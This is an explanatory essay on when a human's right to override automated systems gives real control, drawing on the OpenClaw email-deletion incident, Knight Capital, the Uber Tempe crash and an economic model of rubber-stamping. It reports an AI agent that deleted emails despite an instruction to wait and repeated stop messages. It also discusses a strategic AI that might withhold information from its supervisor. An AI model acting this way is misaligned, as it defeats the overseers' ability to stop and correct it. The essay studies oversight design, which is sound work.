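# When a Human Override Right Amounts to Real Authority

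## What an override right is and where it can fail

An override right is a recognised entitlement to refuse, stop, change or reverse what an automated system does. A pilot holds one over an autopilot, and a loan officer holds one over a credit score. Computer users now hold one over AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that carry out multi-step tasks by running commands, using software and sending messages. Here, "supervisor" means anyone who holds such a right, whatever their job title. A rule or contract can grant the right, but whether it changes what happens depends on the supervisor's time, information, skill and workload, and on how the organisation treats people who intervene.

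In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had an override right that gave her little control over an AI agent. She had asked the agent, OpenClaw, to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting anyway. Willison (2026) reposted her account with her timestamped screenshot of the chat. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 to stop and do nothing, and at 6:03 she tried again in capitals. The agent kept issuing delete commands. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote, referring to the computer running the agent. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she stopped the agent by killing all the processes on that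 machine, after it had deleted hundreds of emails.

Her right to stop the agent was never in doubt. She attributed the failure to compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier part of a long session once it fills the amount of text a model can work with at once. The routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox, as *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) also reports, but the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and her instruction to wait was lost. She was not sure this was the whole explanation, because she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files and wondered whether she had missed one.

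She may also have had a working stop command available. PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* (2026) quotes a reply to her posts claiming that the single word "stop" aborts whatever the agent is doing, but her screenshots show only longer variants. The same article allows that none of it may be real, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI failures, has "reportedly" in its title. Because the case is one person's account, it shows how a stop can fail but not how often this happens.

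### Three forms and one test

Override rights come in three forms. A supervisor can approve or reject each proposed action before the system takes it, interrupt the system while watching it run, or reverse the result after the system has acted. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a talk by the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg that makes much the same distinctions: human approval of outputs ("in the loop"), monitoring with the possibility to intervene ("on the loop"), and correction of results or a human examination after someone contests them.

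The forms differ most in what happens when the supervisor does nothing. Under approval the action doesn't go ahead, but under interruption it continues, so the supervisor has to act quickly after the first visible sign of trouble. Reversal only works on harms that someone can undo. A bank can revisit a loan refusal next week, but nobody can take back a confidential file once a stranger has read it.

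Yue believed she had a right of approval. After compaction removed her instruction, she had only a right of interruption, which she exercised through a chat window on a phone, and no message told her of the change.

A rule can give someone the right to decide (formal authority) without giving effective control over what happens (real authority). Economists have modelled this gap for bosses who sign off on their subordinates' proposals, and judges and regulators face it when they ask whether a person's part in an automated decision was more than a formality. The test for real authority in a particular case is whether the harmful action would have stopped because the supervisor judged it harmful.

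A supervisor has real authority only if the outcome depends on their judgement. The test is whether the outcome would change if the situation stayed the same and only the supervisor's judgement changed. Suppose an automatic spending limit blocks a bad payment a second before a clerk presses "reject". The clerk fails the test because the payment would have been blocked even if the clerk had thought it was fine. A clerk who rejects every payment also fails, because the bad ones would be rejected whatever the clerk thought of them. While Yue was typing on her phone, her judgement did not affect the outcome. She gained real authority only when she reached the Mac mini, and only over whatever mail was still in the inbox.

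### The five stages of an override

An override passes through five stages. The supervisor notices a sign of trouble, diagnoses it, decides to intervene and acts, and then the action takes effect. Six conditions govern how well this goes:

- time to act
- observability, meaning how well a supervisor can tell from the available information what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next
- retained skill
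- headroom, meaning attention and working time left over for an unexpected problem
- organisational backing
- freedom from penalties for false alarms, which are interventions against actions that would have been harmless

A trading failure at the stockbroking firm Knight Capital on 1 August 2012 shows the stages with better records than Yue's. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which Knight neither admitted nor denied when it settled. A technician had copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that routed Knight's share orders. On the eighth, incoming orders triggered an old function that no longer kept count of what it had already traded. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into some 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

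Noticing depends on observability and headroom. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of Knight staff that referred to the router and identified an error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

Diagnosis also needs observability, along with the skill to interpret what is on the screen and enough spare attention to think. At the market open, senior staff noticed a large volume of positions building up in one account. But that account collected positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where these came from. The monitoring tool did not display limits, so a viewer had to know already that this account's limit was $2 million. The tool's reports also lagged and became inaccurate in heavy trading. Nobody went back to the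 97 emails, which pointed to the fault.

The decision to intervene depends on organisational backing and penalties as well as the skill to judge. Cutting a broker off from the market is expensive, and whoever orders it over a fault that proves trivial will have to justify it. Knight had no supervisory procedures to guide staff through a serious incident, and it stayed connected and kept sending orders while its technologists looked for the cause. The SEC's findings address the missing procedures but not whether anyone held back for fear of blame.

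To act, a person needs practised skill with the controls, free hands and permission to use the controls. Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned. The firm also had not linked its monitoring tool to order entry, so a person had to stop trading when a limit was breached.

Whether the action takes effect depends mostly on time, though organisational backing matters again when someone else has to carry out the supervisor's order. The time available runs from the first sign a supervisor could detect to the moment when stopping no longer prevents the harm. The time required is the total the supervisor takes to complete all the stages, so a delay at one stage leaves less time for the others. Knight had 89 minutes between the first email and the market's opening, but because of poor observability, senior staff did not see the positions until losses were already mounting.

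### Multiplying the stages

Since an override succeeds only if every stage does, its chance of success is a product:

P(success) = P(notice) × P(diagnose | notice) × P(decide | diagnose) × P(act | decide) × P(take effect | act)

The upright bar means "given that", and each factor assumes that all the earlier stages have succeeded. A supervisor who succeeds at each stage nine times in ten sounds capable and decently equipped, but the product is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.59, so about four in ten harmful actions get through. To stop nine in ten, each stage would have to succeed about 98 times in a hundred.

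If any stage is at zero, the product is zero and the override right gives no real authority. For the same reason, improving the weakest stage usually helps most. If four stages are at 0.95 and one is at 0.3, the product is 0.24. Perfecting the four good stages raises it only to 0.3, while raising the weak one to 0.6 doubles it to 0.49. Buying supervisors a better dashboard therefore does little to strengthen the right when the problem is a control that does not respond.

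The "given that" matters in practice. A drill that gives operators the diagnosis and times only the shutdown measures how well they act when they are clear-headed and have all the available time. In a real emergency, they reach the control late and possibly still unsure. Multiplying success rates from separate drills will therefore tend to overstate how often the whole chain succeeds. The formula also covers only harmful actions, so the clerk who rejects everything scores a perfect 1. It should be used alongside the test of judgement and a count of false alarms.

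### What the person needs and what the situation allows

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They hold that an overseer is effective if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Epistemic access is enough knowledge of the situation, including which interventions exist and what they would do. Self-control is the ability to settle on any available course of action and follow it through, which a severely sleep-deprived person may lack. Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk, with due regard to other people's interests. All four come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

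In discussing causal power, they warn against "pseudo-options", which only seem to give influence. Their examples are a malfunctioning stop button and a workplace that disregards the overseer's actions by default. Yue's chat messages come close to the malfunctioning button, but if the word "stop" on its own would have worked, she had causal power and lacked epistemic access to it.

The six conditions fit onto these four unevenly.

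| Condition | Where it falls among the four | The connection |
|---|---|---|
| Time to act | Epistemic access; in extreme cases causal power | A few seconds may be too short to understand a warning, and an option open for a split second may close before anyone presses the button |
| Observability | Epistemic access | The overseer needs understandable behaviour and readable inputs and outputs |
| Retained skill | Potentially all four | Training can serve every condition; expertise in the task helps mainly with spotting errors |
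| Headroom | Self-control and epistemic access | Exhaustion and badly designed jobs wear down attention |
| Organisational backing | Causal power and fitting intentions | An employer can disregard interventions, or give one person two conflicting roles |
| Freedom from penalties | Fitting intentions | Someone who must file a report after each override, and expects to have no good explanation, may let the output stand |

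The last row is an awkward fit. A reviewer who wants to catch errors but keeps quiet because the paperwork looks like an accusation does not obviously have the wrong intentions. The employer has discouraged the reviewer from acting on a good intention, and the employer is the one who needs to fix that. Sterz and colleagues also cover ill will, which the six conditions leave out. Their example is a racist overseer of a university admissions system who overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Time, skill and backing would only help that person do more harm.

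They also equate effectiveness with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. That is a claim about who answers for an outcome, and one can use the four conditions without accepting it. The account is conceptual, and they say that linking particular workplace factors to particular conditions will sometimes take considerable empirical research. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) offers a small example of such research, on oversight under time pressure. Workshop participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

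*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds on the four conditions and splits the part about intervening in two. "Oversight capability" is the overseer's ability to act, which includes authority, skill, willingness, a correct understanding of the situation and coordination with colleagues. "Intervention feasibility" is whether an intervention is available, applicable and adequate to the risk in the present circumstances, given its cost, the effort it takes and the harm it might do. Yue on her phone had the authority and the will to intervene, and may have had the skill, since she knew how to kill a process. But she had to go to another room to carry out the intervention she knew would work.

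The separation is useful because the remedies differ. Training, clearer job descriptions and firmer authority raise capability, but they do not install a stop control or make an irreversible action reversible. An organisation that has worked only on capability can end up with what Gaube and colleagues call an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

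An override can be infeasible because the control doesn't exist or because using it would be too disruptive. Sterz and colleagues separate these obstacles, and they count a button that would needlessly halt a whole production line as a real option, though an unattractive one. The obstacles affect different stages. The prospect of disruption makes the supervisor less likely to decide to intervene, while a missing control makes that decision less likely to have any effect. A less disruptive way of stopping makes intervention more likely but doesn't make up for a missing control.

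Gaube and colleagues also draw oversight as a loop, in which the overseer monitors, assesses the risk, decides, intervenes, and then monitors the result. A loop allows further attempts, but the product formula covers only one. Two independent attempts, each with a 0.59 chance of success, would give an 83 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. Yue's attempts were not independent, because every message went through the same chat to the same agent, and whatever made the first fail was still there for the others.

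## Formal and real authority: an economic model of rubber-stamping

A supervisor with a working stop control may still approve nearly everything, because finding out whether a proposal is bad takes more effort than it seems worth. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) built a model in which approving proposals without checking them is often sensible. Their examples include a board and its managers, or a thesis adviser and a student, where one side has the right to decide and the other may know more.

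### Why an uninformed principal approves

The model has a principal, who holds formal authority, and an agent (here a human subordinate, not an AI), who looks for projects and proposes one. There are at least three possible projects, and at first they all look alike. Each brings the principal some profit and the agent some private benefit, such as experience, perks or easier work. Doing nothing brings both zero. For both the principal and the agent, at least one project is so bad that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing.

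The principal and the agent can each investigate the projects. Each learns either every project's payoffs or nothing, and more effort raises the chance of learning them. If the principal learns the payoffs, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the agent proposes. If she learns nothing and the agent proposes a project, she can refuse it and get zero, pick another project blindly and risk a disaster, or approve. Approving gives her a positive profit on average, because the agent's favourite project tends to be at least fairly good for her too. So she approves, and the agent has real authority even though she could overrule him.

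A principal can rubber-stamp proposals in this way without being lazy or misplacing her trust. She knows that some of the projects she approves are not the best ones for her. But she decides based on her opinion of the proposer, so she gives the same answer whether the proposal is good or poor.

### What checking is worth

The model uses these symbols:

- B is the principal's profit from the project she likes best, and b is the agent's private benefit from the one he likes best.
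- α is the share of B that she can expect from his favourite project, and β is the share of b that he can expect from hers. Both are above 0 and at most 1.
- E is the chance that the principal learns the payoffs, and g_P(E) is what that effort costs her.
- e is the chance that the agent learns them, and g_A(e) is what that effort costs him.

When the principal holds formal authority, the expected payoffs are:

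u_P = EB + (1 − E)eαB − g_P(E)

u_A = Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g_A(e)

In the first line, the principal is informed with probability E and gets B. Otherwise she depends on the agent, who has a proposal with probability e, and she expects αB from approving it. The disutility of her effort is subtracted from the total.

Raising E slightly gains her B in the cases where she becomes informed, but in those cases she gives up the αeB she would have expected anyway. She therefore adds effort until the net gain equals the cost of a little more effort, written g_P′(E):

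(1 − αe)B = g_P′(E)

Each extra bit of effort costs more than the last, so when the left side is smaller she stops sooner.

Suppose the agent is informed 95 per cent of the time (e = 0.95). The marginal value of being informed is then (1 − 0.855)B, or about 0.15B, if α = 0.9, and (1 − 0.475)B, or about 0.53B, if α = 0.5. Checking is worth more than three and a half times as much at the lower α, so there is less incentive to check an agent that is usually right.

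To see how this affects bad proposals, suppose that the cost function g_P(E) is ½BE², which gives E = 1 − αe, and that α is the chance that the principal and the agent prefer the same project. The principal is then informed about 15 per cent of the time with the first agent and 53 per cent with the second. The first agent makes far fewer bad proposals, but each has about an 86 per cent chance of passing, against 48 per cent for the second agent's. Overall, bad proposals pass in about 8 decisions in 100 with the first agent and 23 in 100 with the second. The first agent therefore still gives better results in this example, even though the principal is much less likely to stop each bad proposal it makes.

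These figures assume that both sides investigate at the same time. More often, a reviewer starts after receiving the proposal. In Aghion and Tirole's version for that case, the condition becomes (1 − α)B = g_P′(E), and the two marginal values fall to 0.1B and 0.5B. The reviewer has less incentive to investigate because the agent has already found something to propose.

The model also assumes that the first bit of effort is almost no burden, so the principal always checks a little. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) instead assumes that every unit of effort is equally burdensome, and finds that above a certain level of AI proficiency, the person makes no effort at all. This probably better describes a reviewer who has to open a long file before learning anything.

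*The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants played principal and agent for money, each choosing an effort level that set their chance of being informed. The model's main predictions about what raises or lowers effort held up. But participants who held the right to decide put in substantially more effort than the model's equilibrium, and repetition did not reduce it. Among subordinates, 30 to 50 per cent chose zero effort, although a little effort would nearly always have earned them more. Holding the right seems to motivate people beyond what they earn from it, which counts against the bleakest reading of the model. However, participants exerted effort just by picking a number, which is much easier to keep up than spending hours reading output that is almost always fine.

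### Overload, urgency and initiative

A principal with m agents has to split her attention, and the burden of checking each one depends on her total effort, mE: (1 − αe)B = g_P′(mE). As m grows, her effort per agent, E, falls and she approves more proposals unread.

Urgency has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole consider an opportunity that expires, where each minute of checking is a minute of lost profit. Ignoring interest, the principal should approve without checking if α/(1 − α) is at least her initial chance per minute of learning the truth, multiplied by the minutes the opportunity will last. If that chance is one in ten, checking is worthwhile only when the opportunity lasts more than 10 minutes with α = 0.5, or more than 90 minutes with α = 0.9.

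Checking more also discourages the agent. His effort condition is (1 − E)b = g_A′(e), so the more often the principal is informed and able to overrule him, the less he gains from finding a good project. Using the earlier values of E, his marginal reward is about 0.86b under the lax principal and 0.48b under the stricter one. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with the policing of known wrongs such as embezzlement, where more checking improves behaviour. In their model the principal needs the agent to discover something, and he puts in less effort if she is likely to discard what he finds.

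Aghion and Tirole conclude that a superior may benefit from a reputation for overruling subordinates only on important matters. They distinguish this from rubber-stamping because she chooses to let small things go. They also find that when the number of subordinates is chosen optimally, the superior is always overloaded. She has more subordinates than would be justified if their behaviour stayed the same, because they have more reason to show initiative when she is too busy to interfere.

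### When the supervisor is an employee

In the model, the principal bears the loss from a bad decision. The supervisor of an automated system is often an employee who bears only a small part of that loss, so B in the effort condition shrinks to the employee's personal stake, while the effort required stays the same.

This also changes who benefits when the proposer improves. With the cost function used above, raising αe from 0.2 to 0.4 increases the principal's payoff from 0.52B to 0.58B, entirely because she spends less effort on checking. She checks so much less that the expected profit before subtracting effort falls from 0.84B to 0.76B. (Once αe passes 0.5, better proposals raise this figure too.) An owner who does her own checking is still better off overall, but if an employee does the checking, the employee saves the effort and the firm gets worse decisions.

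Dell'Acqua's field experiment, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, found a loss of this kind. It hired 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 job applications each. Some received recommendations from an AI that was right about 85 per cent of the time, and others from one that was right about 75 per cent of the time. The recruiters knew the quality of their AI and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Those with the better AI spent less time on the applications and judged them less accurately than those with the weaker AI. The effect was driven by more experienced recruiters, who improved on the weaker AI's advice when they thought for themselves.

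Raising the accuracy bonus to encourage careful review becomes more expensive as the AI improves, as *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) shows. If the AI is wrong one time in ten, careful reading can correct at most one answer in ten. If it is wrong one time in a hundred, the same reading can correct only a tenth as many, so the bonus per correct answer has to be ten times as large to motivate the same care. Yin, Su and Li prove that under any payment rule based only on observed accuracy, the required pay grows without limit as errors become rare. They propose planting known errors among the real tasks and paying reviewers to catch them, since the employer controls how often these errors appear. The result assumes that reviewers care only about pay and effort, but the behavior of Fehr and colleagues' participants suggests that people who hold a decision right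 care about more than that.

Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, suggests a way to reduce the effort oversight takes, which is to use AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. In the model, α then varies by type of proposal, so the supervisor can focus on the types where α is low. If a system has the same average reliability but its errors are scattered, the supervisor can't tell which proposals need more checking.

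### When the proposer is software

Finished software doesn't put in less effort when it is repeatedly overruled, as a human subordinate does, so e stays the same however high E goes. This removes the model's main argument against frequent overruling. It also removes the benefit of overloading the principal, which came from the subordinate's extra initiative, and leaves only the drawbacks.

This holds only while the software doesn't adapt to being overruled. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies Aghion and Tirole's model to a robot that acts strategically, and points out that a human with an off switch also needs enough information to know when to use it. The robot may have a reason to withhold that information. In the original model, a subordinate volunteers information that makes the principal's checking easier only if β is greater than e, that is, if he expects more from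 her informed choice than from his own chance of getting his way. A capable proposer whose aims differ from the supervisor's fails that condition. Most software today probably has no motive to withhold information, but a supervisor who relies on the system's own account of its actions could be misled if it does.

The model leaves out the mistakes that software makes. An informed agent in the model knows every payoff and proposes a poor project only because he prefers it. For an AI system, α has to cover mistakes as well as mismatched aims, and the supervisor usually doesn't know its value. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which models the checking of AI drafts, concludes that a worker should stop checking only when the error rate is below a threshold. It adds that this rate has to be estimated from audited drafts. A supervisor who has begun to rubber-stamp no longer collects that evidence.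 Even earlier results may not carry over, as Summer Yue found after getting good results with a test inbox.

### When one proposal can be ruinous

Blind approval is rational in the model because the agent's favourite project is, on average, better for the principal than nothing. The risk of a rare catastrophe can make it irrational. Suppose a supervisor can only say yes or no to a stream of actions. Each harmless action saves $1, and one in a thousand is harmful. If a harmful action costs $100, approving everything unread still earns about 90 cents per action, and perfect checking would add only 10 cents. If it costs $10,000, approving everything loses about $9 per action. A supervisor who can't check should refuse every action once a harmful one costs more than $999.

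A supervisor is unlikely to learn from experience which side of that line they are on. After 500 actions, there is still a 61 per cent chance that none has been harmful, in which case the supervisor cannot tell the stream from one that contains no harmful actions at all.

Aghion and Tirole acknowledge in a footnote that formal authority becomes entirely useless to an uninformed principal only because she would accept any project the agent might reasonably propose over no project at all. If one of those projects would cause her a loss, she can still use her authority without investigating, by refusing to sign until the agent shows that his proposal isn't that one. This requires what they call hard information, meaning evidence that she can verify without effort. An AI agent that wants to delete files, for example, would have to show its supervisor a backup that she can open, rather than just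 tell her that it has made one.

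## Time to act before the harm is done

A supervisor who asks to see a backup before allowing a deletion still needs time to open it. Whether an override arrives in time depends on two quantities. The time available, which ends when stopping no longer prevents the harm, depends on how fast the harm develops and how early it shows. The time required differs between people and occasions, and it is the sum of the five stages:

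time required = notice + diagnose + decide + act + take effect

The override works only if this total is no longer than the time available.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar breakdown for drivers who take back control from an automated car: perceiving the signal, processing it, choosing a response, moving the hands and feet into position, and steering or braking. The car then still has to slow down. This last interval is easy to leave out because the person has already acted, but a stop command that takes five seconds to reach a machine uses up five seconds of the window.

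### Why the average response is a poor guide

Response times usually have a lopsided distribution, because nobody can respond in less than zero seconds but a few people take several times as long as the rest. A common model is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the response time follows a bell curve.

Suppose the time supervisors require is lognormally distributed, with a median of 10 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.5. The share who finish within t seconds is Φ(ln(t/10)/0.5), where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below x. About 8 per cent then finish within 5 seconds, 50 per cent within 10 seconds and about 92 per cent within 20 seconds. For 99 per cent to finish in time, the window has to be 32 seconds.

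The mean response time in this example is 11.3 seconds. If the window is exactly that long, four responses in ten arrive too late. If the stop command takes an extra 5 seconds to work, a 20-second window leaves the person 15 seconds to respond, and the share of responses in time falls from 92 to 79 per cent. If the window instead varies independently of the response time, with a median of 20 seconds and the same spread, about 84 per cent of overrides succeed.

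Designers therefore have to compare the time available with the distribution of times people need to intervene, and decide what fraction of interventions they will accept coming too late. Assuming a single reaction time, as Boeing did for pilots of the 737 MAX, hides that choice.

### What takeover experiments measured

Zhang and colleagues gathered 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Nearly all the studies used driving simulators. Takeover time was the interval between a request or critical event and the driver's first intervention, such as braking, steering or pressing a button. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

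That last figure, 2.72 seconds, is an average of averages, so many drivers took longer. It doesn't establish a safe minimum, although *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes it as generally considered the minimum a driver needs to regain control safely. Zhang and colleagues warn that their analysis can't show how much time is safe, because collisions depend on the outliers. They found that conditions with a higher mean also had a larger standard deviation (a correlation of 0.82), so whatever slows the typical driver probably also lengthens the slowest responses.

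The reported averages may also understate how long drivers would take in a real emergency. They left out participants who never responded. Most of the studies tested the same people under several conditions, and drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds. Most of the experiments also measured the time from an explicit request to take over, which makes the need to act easy to notice. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that drivers initiate many interventions on the road themselves, without such a signal.

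The averages could also overstate how long people need, because people who have more time use more of it. In experiments that compared a long time budget with a short one, the long budget raised the mean takeover time by 1.35 seconds. The 19.79-second average came from participants who had a 60-second countdown. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their posture, so those who responded slowly may have been able to respond faster.

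*Looking at the Driver/Rider in Autonomous Vehicles to Predict Take-Over Readiness* (2018) summarises a simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues in which drivers received a request to take over either 5 or 7 seconds before a hazard. Drivers given 5 seconds reacted faster but took over less well than those given 7.

Drivers can also touch the controls well before they regain good control. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* timed the two separately in 540 takeovers. Drivers took 3.12 seconds on average to press the takeover button, with a range of 1.95 to 5.55. They then needed another 3.89 seconds on average to regain control, and 21.20 seconds in the slowest case. A study that measured only the time to the button press would have missed more than half of the average total time and most of its variation. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally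 Automated Driving* cites an experiment in which some drivers pressed the brake and then did nothing more to prevent a collision.

### Operator-action times in nuclear plants

Designers of nuclear plants allow for slow human responses by not relying on operators at the start of an accident. Under a common European convention, a safety analysis cannot assume that operators will act to limit an accident in its first 30 minutes, so automatic systems have to keep the plant safe until then. In the United States, the industry standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 sets minimum times before an analysis can assume operator action, with separate allowances for working out what is wrong and for operating the controls.

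Operators may act sooner, and usually will, but the rule only requires the plant to survive if they don't. In the lognormal example, the equivalent rule would assume no human help for the first 30 seconds, by which time nearly 99 per cent of supervisors would have responded. The drawback is that someone has to build, test and maintain automatic protection that is enough on its own for the whole period, and a car or a trading system may not have such protection.

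### Tempe: an alert 0.2 seconds before impact

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car with an operator at the wheel struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

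| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The car's radar first detects the pedestrian, and the software classes her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, bringing her into an attentive driver's normal field of view |
| 1.2 | The software identifies an emergency and holds back braking for one second, with no alert |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
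| 0.2 | An alert sounds |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |

Uber's design relied on the operator as the main protection in an emergency but gave her only 0.2 seconds' notice. The shortest of the 520 average takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected was more than three times as long. According to the car's log, the same operator had taken control about 19 minutes earlier, 3 seconds after the car alerted her that the automation was disengaging.

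By the time of the alert, it was too late to stop the car. NTSB estimated that full braking had to begin within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve, or about 2 seconds before impact. That may be a little strict, since it subtracts the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time left at cruising speed, and a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance. At the braking rate police measured, stopping from 44 mph takes about 70 feet, which the car covered in about 1.1 seconds, so braking could have begun as late as 1.1 seconds before impact. By that estimate, there was barely time to stop when the software identified the emergency, and that time ran out during the second in which the software held back both the brakes and the alert.

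The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the pedestrian and start responding, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The operator was streaming a video on her phone. The car didn't warn her until that time had passed, so she could have acted in time only by noticing the pedestrian herself.

### Knight Capital: 45 minutes without a diagnosis

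Knight Capital's staff had far longer to act in 2012. The harm built up over 45 minutes of faulty trading, and the eventual loss averaged roughly $10 million a minute, so stopping at almost any point would have prevented further harm. The staff spent the time diagnosing the problem while the system was still connected.

One attempted repair made things worse. According to the SEC, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Incoming orders then triggered the old, defective function on those servers too.

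Staff can stop a system once they have enough evidence that something is badly wrong, without the correct diagnosis that a repair requires. If a firm decides beforehand what evidence is enough, its staff can act sooner and find the cause afterwards. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Such a rule would have carried a risk, because the router handled about 1 per cent of all trading in listed US shares and a needless disconnection would have interrupted that trading.

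### Four ways to lengthen the window

**Earlier warning** gives the person more time to act. In Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash, the car's factory-fitted warning system would have alerted the driver 2.5 seconds before impact. Uber had switched that system off during automated driving, partly because its radar was likely to interfere with Uber's own.

A warning can also prepare the supervisor before any action is needed. In an experiment reported in *How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers' Takeover*, some drivers were asked to watch the road before they were asked to take over. Fewer than 2.6 per cent of them took control before looking at the road, compared with 18 to 26 per cent of drivers who were not asked to watch the road first.

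Earlier warnings produce more false alarms, because early evidence is weaker. Uber delayed its car's emergency response by a second to avoid violent manoeuvres over hazards that didn't exist. The longest notice also isn't always the best. *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems* found that drivers took over faster with an interval of 5 or 7 seconds than with one of 3 or 9.

**Delayed execution** makes the window close later. An email program can hold a message for 20 seconds after someone presses "send", and a bank can hold a large transfer overnight. For an AI agent that issues commands faster than anyone can read them, a hold may be the only way to create a window.

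A hold delays harmless actions too. Suppose one action in a thousand is harmful, actions run one after another, and a supervisor with the response times above can spot trouble as soon as each hold begins. Lengthening the hold from 5 to 20 seconds adds about four hours of waiting per thousand actions and raises the chance of stopping the harmful one from 8 to 92 per cent. That is about five hours of waiting for each extra harmful action stopped, which is reasonable for wire transfers but far too long for spelling corrections.

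The effect of a delay also depends on which action it holds back. In Tempe, Uber's one-second pause delayed braking while the car kept moving, so it used up time the supervisor had to act. A pause adds time only if it also pauses the dangerous process and the supervisor knows this.

**Reversible actions** let a supervisor intervene after the fact. If an agent moves files to a folder that keeps them for 30 days instead of deleting them immediately, the supervisor has a month to recover them rather than seconds. This approach is attractive where most actions are harmless, because the system doesn't have to slow down.

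Someone has to pay for the storage and make sure the files can still be restored. Retention also conflicts with the purpose of some deletions, such as erasing personal data at a customer's request. The time available to prevent harm can be shorter than the stated undo period. If colleagues start work from a wrongly altered spreadsheet on the first day, restoring the old version on the twentieth won't undo what they did with the wrong one. And an undo period doesn't help if nobody checks the results before it ends.

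**A system that stops by default when its supervisor doesn't respond** can make a late response less harmful. The Uber car did this for expected events, such as leaving its mapped area. It alerted the operator in advance, and if she did nothing, it sounded a second alert and began to slow down. A slow response would then lead to a stopped car rather than a collision. Some studies cited in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* go further and recommend stopping the car automatically, without asking the driver, in situations where they found that drivers could hardly ever stabilise it after taking over.

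If the system stops by default when the supervisor doesn't answer, a late answer causes a delay instead of an accident. The supervisor can diagnose the problem while nothing is moving, then decide whether to resume. But every missed message also halts the work, including harmless work that could have run overnight. A firm that finds these halts too expensive will be tempted to let the system run longer without an answer, which reduces the protection.

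Stopping also has to be safe. A car that halts in a fast lane may cause a crash, and a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so it still needs cooling. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its designers have to find another state that is safe enough to hold while the crew works out what is wrong.

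## Seeing what the system is doing

To work out what is wrong, a crew needs a view of what the aircraft and its automation are doing. Observability comes down to five things that any supervisor needs to see:

- **The system's present state.** At Knight Capital, senior staff saw positions building up in an account but could not tell where they came from.
- **Its goal or mode**, meaning which set of rules it is currently following. A pilot who has the mode wrong can enter a sensible number and get a dangerous descent.
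- **Its next action.** A supervisor who sees only completed actions has no chance to refuse one.
- **How near it is to its limits.** Otherwise a system that is barely coping looks the same as one with plenty in reserve.
- **Whether an intervention has worked.** At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a panel light showed that the signal to close a relief valve had gone out. Operators took it to mean that the valve had closed, but it had stuck open, and the reactor lost cooling water for more than two hours.

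### Silent compensation

When automation compensates well for a fault, it can keep operators from noticing how close it is to its limits. *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989) describes a China Airlines 747 whose outer right engine slowly lost power in 1985. The autopilot countered the resulting turn to the right until it could correct no further. By then the crew had too little time to find the cause. The plane rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they regained control, and it was severely damaged.

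If d is the size of the disturbance and c is the largest correction the automation can make, then in a simplified version of this case:

visible error = max(0, d − c)

The visible error stays at zero until the disturbance, d, exceeds the most the autopilot can correct, c, so a crew watching only the aircraft's path cannot see the fault growing. Suppose the disturbance starts at zero and grows each minute by 1 per cent of c. The path looks normal for 100 minutes. If a message appeared when the autopilot reached 30 per cent of its capacity, the crew would have 70 minutes' warning. Showing how much of its capacity the automation is using therefore gives the supervisor more time to respond, even though the fault grows just as fast.

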